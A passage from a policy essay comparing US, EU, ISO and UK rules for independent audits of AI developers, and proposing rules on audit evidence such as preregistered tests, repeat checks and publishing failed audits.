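Still, the accord could have an effect a year before the Illinois audits begin. Companies may find it embarrassing to break a public promise to the president, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the framework binding. Federal rules could also replace part of the Illinois system. The state may accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if the federal requirements, including those on independent audits, are at least substantially equivalent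 to its own. The accord's published deadlines would not meet that test.

### The EU code and the international standards

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show that they comply by following the Act's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the independent tests if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they search early and can't find a suitable evaluator.

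The developer selects the evaluators, but the code sets their qualifications and calls for them to have adequate access, information and time. Developers must send their safety reports to the European AI Office, which supervises them. The public may get only a summary, and only if publication is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

The code has one of the better rules on evidence. It calls for scientifically rigorous tests. This includes that they measure what they are meant to measure, that their results apply outside the test setting and that others can reproduce those results. Many of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed would probably not meet that standard. The exception for developers that can't find an evaluator is understandable while experts are scarce, but it could excuse a company that failed to find one because it offered too little money or time.

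ISO/IEC 42001, the standard behind KPMG Australia's certificate, covers a company's management system for AI, not the quality of any particular product. The company must evaluate how effective its management system is, but it largely chooses what to measure.

ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for the certifiers, including the competence their auditors need. It adds to an older standard for all management-system certifiers, under which a firm that helped a client design its system must wait at least two years before certifying it. Together, the two standards could stop consultants from certifying their own advice, which matters because many firms in this market sell both advice and certification. An accreditation body such as UKAS can check whether certifiers follow these rules. The client still chooses and pays the certifier, and the detailed report normally stays private. Neither standard requires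 evidence that certified companies cause less harm than others.

### The UK's three models and the AI Assurance Levels

The British government has considered three ways to improve the quality of assurance. Under what DSIT calls professionalisation, individual assessors would earn a qualification or join a professional register. Under process certification, a firm would obtain a quality mark for a particular method, such as its way of auditing for bias. Under accreditation, a body such as UKAS would check the firm as a whole.

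DSIT prefers professionalisation for now because it thinks the market is too young for the other two. Certifying a method could suggest that experts agree on it when they don't, and a firm might be slow to improve a method it had paid to certify. DSIT cites a survey about the Common Criteria, a certification scheme for security products, which found that many firms stayed out because of the cost. Approval took six months to a year on average, by which time a method for testing AI could be out of date.

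These are good reasons for delay, but professional qualifications only exclude people who don't know how to do the work, which is part of the problem. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more honestly when someone other than the companies they audited assigned and paid them, so they already knew how to do the work. DSIT's consortium is to write a code of ethics, a skills framework and a list of the information assessors need. The government has also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods, but none of these measures yet changes who pays for an assessment.

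Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. It has four AI Assurance Levels:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI.
- Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's own statements and a broader look at the organisation. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
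- Level 3 would leave still less to trust, but is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- Level 4, also not yet feasible, would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

The scale would help readers tell a two-week document review from a long investigation. If the White House accord required a Level 2 audit, companies would find it harder to comply with a token contract. But a level describes the audit, not the safety of the company. An auditor could conclude at Level 4, with great confidence, that a developer was reckless. A developer that advertised "Level 2" without giving the auditor's conclusion could easily mislead customers.

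### How the rules compare

The table shows what each law, agreement, standard or proposal provides. For the White House accord, it covers the commitments that have deadlines.

| | Who chooses and pays | Who approves the auditor | Guaranteed access | What the public sees | Proof that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Developer | Nobody | All materials reasonably necessary | Summary and redacted report | None required |
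| California AB 1405 | Company under audit | State registers it, without endorsement | None, but auditor must report gaps to client | Auditor's details and procedures | Auditor explains the basis for claims about its methods |
| California SB 813 | Company, if it wants an assessment | State designates it | None | State's criteria for auditors | Applicant submits its metrics and methods |
| White House accord | Developer | Nobody | None | Timetable for controls | None required |
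| EU code of practice | Developer | Nobody, but the code sets qualifications | Adequate access, information and time | Sometimes a summary | Tests must be valid and reproducible |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 | Company seeking the certificate | Accreditation body, if the certifier is accredited | Enough to audit the management system | Certificate | Company evaluates its own system |
| UK roadmap | Customer | Professional body, certifier or UKAS, depending on the model | None yet | Nothing yet | None required |
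| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Undecided | Publicly backed accreditor | Deep, but varies with the level | Summary or redacted report | Public studies of audit quality |

Under every rule now in place, the developer or customer chooses the auditor, and nobody has to show that audits reduce harm. The rules on conflicts of interest are much more detailed than anything in HIPAA's line on security training, but the rules on results are barely more demanding.

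Nobody can study an audit system before it exists, so a new law can't fairly be expected to come with proof of its effect. Legislators could instead include a plan to measure that effect. From January 2029, the Illinois agency must publish yearly totals of serious incidents and may recommend changes to the act. But the first totals will cover at most one year of audits, and the incidents the act defines should be so rare that a rise or fall would be weak evidence of the audits' effect.

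### Who should examine AI companies

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, to work under a publicly backed accreditor. The government would approve the accreditor's standards, and the accreditor could withdraw approval from bad auditors. Private firms can pay specialists more than most governments do, and can change their methods faster than legislators can change a law. With deep confidential access, auditors could also check details that a developer can't safely publish. Brundage and colleagues also say that governments could create demand by requiring audits of the AI they buy, particularly for health and defence.

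Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that could gain from this plan, including AVERI, METR, the AI Underwriting Company and the testing firm UL Solutions. The paper does include a warning that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise", and its independence rules would restrict some of these organisations. A more serious difficulty is that the accreditor would have to recruit skilled inspectors from the small group of people whom auditors and developers are already trying to hire.

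Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, wants accredited assessors to have a larger role. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that the White House accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts, so two companies could both keep their promise with audits of very different quality. The assurance profession has spent decades writing rules on these matters for finance, cybersecurity and privacy, and AI assessments could use them now instead of waiting until 2028.

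Schellman sells accredited assurance, including audit work for AIUC-1, so it would benefit if customers insisted on accreditation. Desai discloses this interest, and her criticism of the accord is still correct. But accredited professions have a mixed record. Licensed accountants sign SOC 2 reports, yet their professional body has had to tell peer reviewers to look for copied work. A strict accreditation rule could also exclude METR, which has published some of the most detailed criticism of developers. Desai accepts that neither technical evaluators nor traditional assurance firms are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. Teams that include both would be sensible.

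The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) is more cautious about creating a market by law. The centre, a digital rights non-profit, warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect most people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It says New York City's law was too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much.

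This warning applies to the Illinois act. Its audits concern disasters that kill or injure dozens of people or cost a billion dollars. They have little to do with a chatbot that gives one patient dangerous advice or a program that rejects qualified job applicants. Legislators had a reason to start with catastrophes, but a company could advertise a clean Illinois audit to customers who assume it covers ordinary faults.

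The Center for Democracy and Technology also doubts that the science is ready. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. The paper lists eight factors that assessments need to be effective and does not reject them altogether. The main argument against waiting for the science to improve is that developers are releasing more capable models in the meantime. An imperfect audit with clearly stated limits may be better than none, provided that a legislature doesn't treat it as a reason to drop other protections.

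Direct government testing would remove the auditor's fee. Government testers could use classified information about weapons or cyberattacks that a private firm may not see. They could run the same tests on every company's model and publish a comparison, which is difficult for an auditor bound by separate confidentiality agreements. A government can also act on what it finds, as the Gujarat board did when it threatened to close the dirtiest plants.

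The United States already has two arrangements for government scrutiny of AI models, and developers can decline both. On 5 May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with several developers for access to models before release, according to the accounting firm EY. An executive order of 2 June then set up a voluntary review of new frontier models.

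The history of that order also shows the main weakness of government testing, which is that a government tester can lose its mandate, much as an auditor can lose a client for being too strict. President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order on his first day back in office and introduced the new review 17 months later (PPC Land, 2026). O'Brien (2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner's complaint that the administration had to redo something it had "hastily dismantled". EY reports that the White House had shelved an earlier draft after officials and companies worried about its effect on innovation.

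Public testing and private auditing can work together. Public testers could concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks, where they have secret information and most need the power to act. Private auditors could examine companies' records and internal controls, with a public body assigning them and checking some of their work. This would cost more than relying on one group, but a developer would have to satisfy two examiners with different employers and incentives.

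### Five rules on evidence

Better rules on independence would make auditors more willing to report bad news, but poor tests would remain uninformative. Five further rules would help make tests informative, and few current laws or standards contain any of them in full.

California could adopt several of these rules without a new law, because the agency that runs the auditor register may issue regulations and add professional standards. The state also has until January 2028 to decide what verification organisations must do. Illinois would probably need to amend its act to impose similar duties, although its auditors could follow the rules voluntarily. The costs below are illustrative because nobody has published prices for this kind of audit.

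#### Fix the criteria in advance

Before testing begins, the auditor should file a plan with the regulator that states the model version, the tests, the number of attempts and the result that would count as a failure. This would prevent companies and auditors from choosing a favourable measure afterwards. If an unsafe model had a 20% chance of passing each of ten independent tests by luck, its chance of passing at least one would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A developer that could choose which result to publish would therefore usually have a pass to report.

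Writing the plan might take a few days. The bigger drawback is less flexibility, because a red team often learns what to try next from the last attack. Auditors should be free to pursue new ideas during testing, but should report those findings separately from the planned ones. The regulator should keep the plan's details confidential until testing ends, or the developer could train the model to pass.

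#### Use comparison groups where possible

A company that claims a safeguard works should test copies of the system with and without it. This would avoid the main weakness of KnowBe4's benchmark and may cost little for a customer chatbot.

Testing whether audits themselves work is harder, because there may be only about ten large frontier developers in Illinois. If the state audited a random five, it would have no realistic chance of detecting an effect. It could instead randomise which controls are audited within each company. Suppose ten developers each have 40 safety controls, such as a rule that two people must approve access to a model. An auditor could examine a random half of each company's controls closely, then check all 400 a year later. If 10% of the closely examined controls had lapsed, compared with 20% of the others, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting the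 difference.

The second inspection would be the main expense, and it would roughly triple the number of controls examined. The audit might also make staff more careful about everything, which would hide some of its benefit. And a lapsed control is only a proxy for harm. But the results would be better evidence than any legislature now has, and no company would have to go without an audit.

#### Have a second team repeat some checks

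A regulator should choose a second team to repeat a random part of each audit. This addresses the problem in Gujarat, where auditors invented readings that nobody checked. If an auditor has falsified 10 of 100 results and the second team repeats 20 of them at random, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of those 20 is false.

If an audit costs $1 million, repeating a fifth of it might cost around $200,000, plus the time needed to arrange access. For the smallest company covered by the Illinois act, $200,000 is 0.04% of annual revenue. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of running the act, so the state has a way to collect the money without letting developers choose who receives it.

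The second team would also need the original records and the same version of the model. California's ten-year rule helps with the records. In Illinois, a developer that forbids notes and copies should have to keep the evidence in a sealed file on its own premises. Each additional team increases the risk of a leak, so for the most sensitive material the regulator might allow only two or three people to repeat the work.

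#### Publish failures and unfinished audits

California will publicly list auditors but not the audits they conduct. A company that dislikes one firm's draft report could end the contract and hire another firm. Even in Illinois, the duty to publish begins when the developer receives the audit report, so it may not cover an audit the developer stopped early. Companies should have to register each audit before it starts and later report whether it was completed, what it found and why any auditor left. Outsiders could then see the kind of selection that may have occurred among New York's employers.

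Auditors should also publish how many of their audits ended with a serious finding. If one client in ten has a serious problem, the chance that a competent auditor finds none in 40 audits is about 1.5%. A firm with that record would either have unusually good clients or be missing serious problems.

A list of audits would cost little to maintain. Publishing audit failures could be riskier, because attackers might exploit a weakness and injured customers might use the report in court. Delaying publication by perhaps 90 days would give the developer time to fix a flaw. If audits are voluntary, some companies will avoid them for fear of bad publicity, so a publication rule works best where the law requires an audit.

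#### Let findings expire when the model changes

Under the Illinois act, a large developer could truthfully cite a January audit in November, even if it had replaced the model several times since. When the developer releases a substantially modified model, it must publish a summary of its own risk assessments, but it doesn't need a new audit. Its framework also describes how it decides which changes are substantial. Similarly, visitors to websites with TRUSTe's seal couldn't tell which reviews were up to date.

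Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, reviewing major releases when they occur, and monitoring fast-changing systems automatically. This would cost less than a full audit after every change. If a full audit costs $2 million and rerunning the automated tests costs $50,000, a developer that changes its model six times a year would pay $12 million for six full audits, but $2.25 million for one full audit and five reruns.

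Someone other than the developer should define which changes to a model trigger a new test. These could include any further training, removal of a safeguard or new ability to act outside a conversation, such as access to email. Automated tests will miss some new dangers, so a large jump in capability should still require people to examine the model again. Until they finish, the developer should have to mark the old finding as expired in any advertising that cites it.
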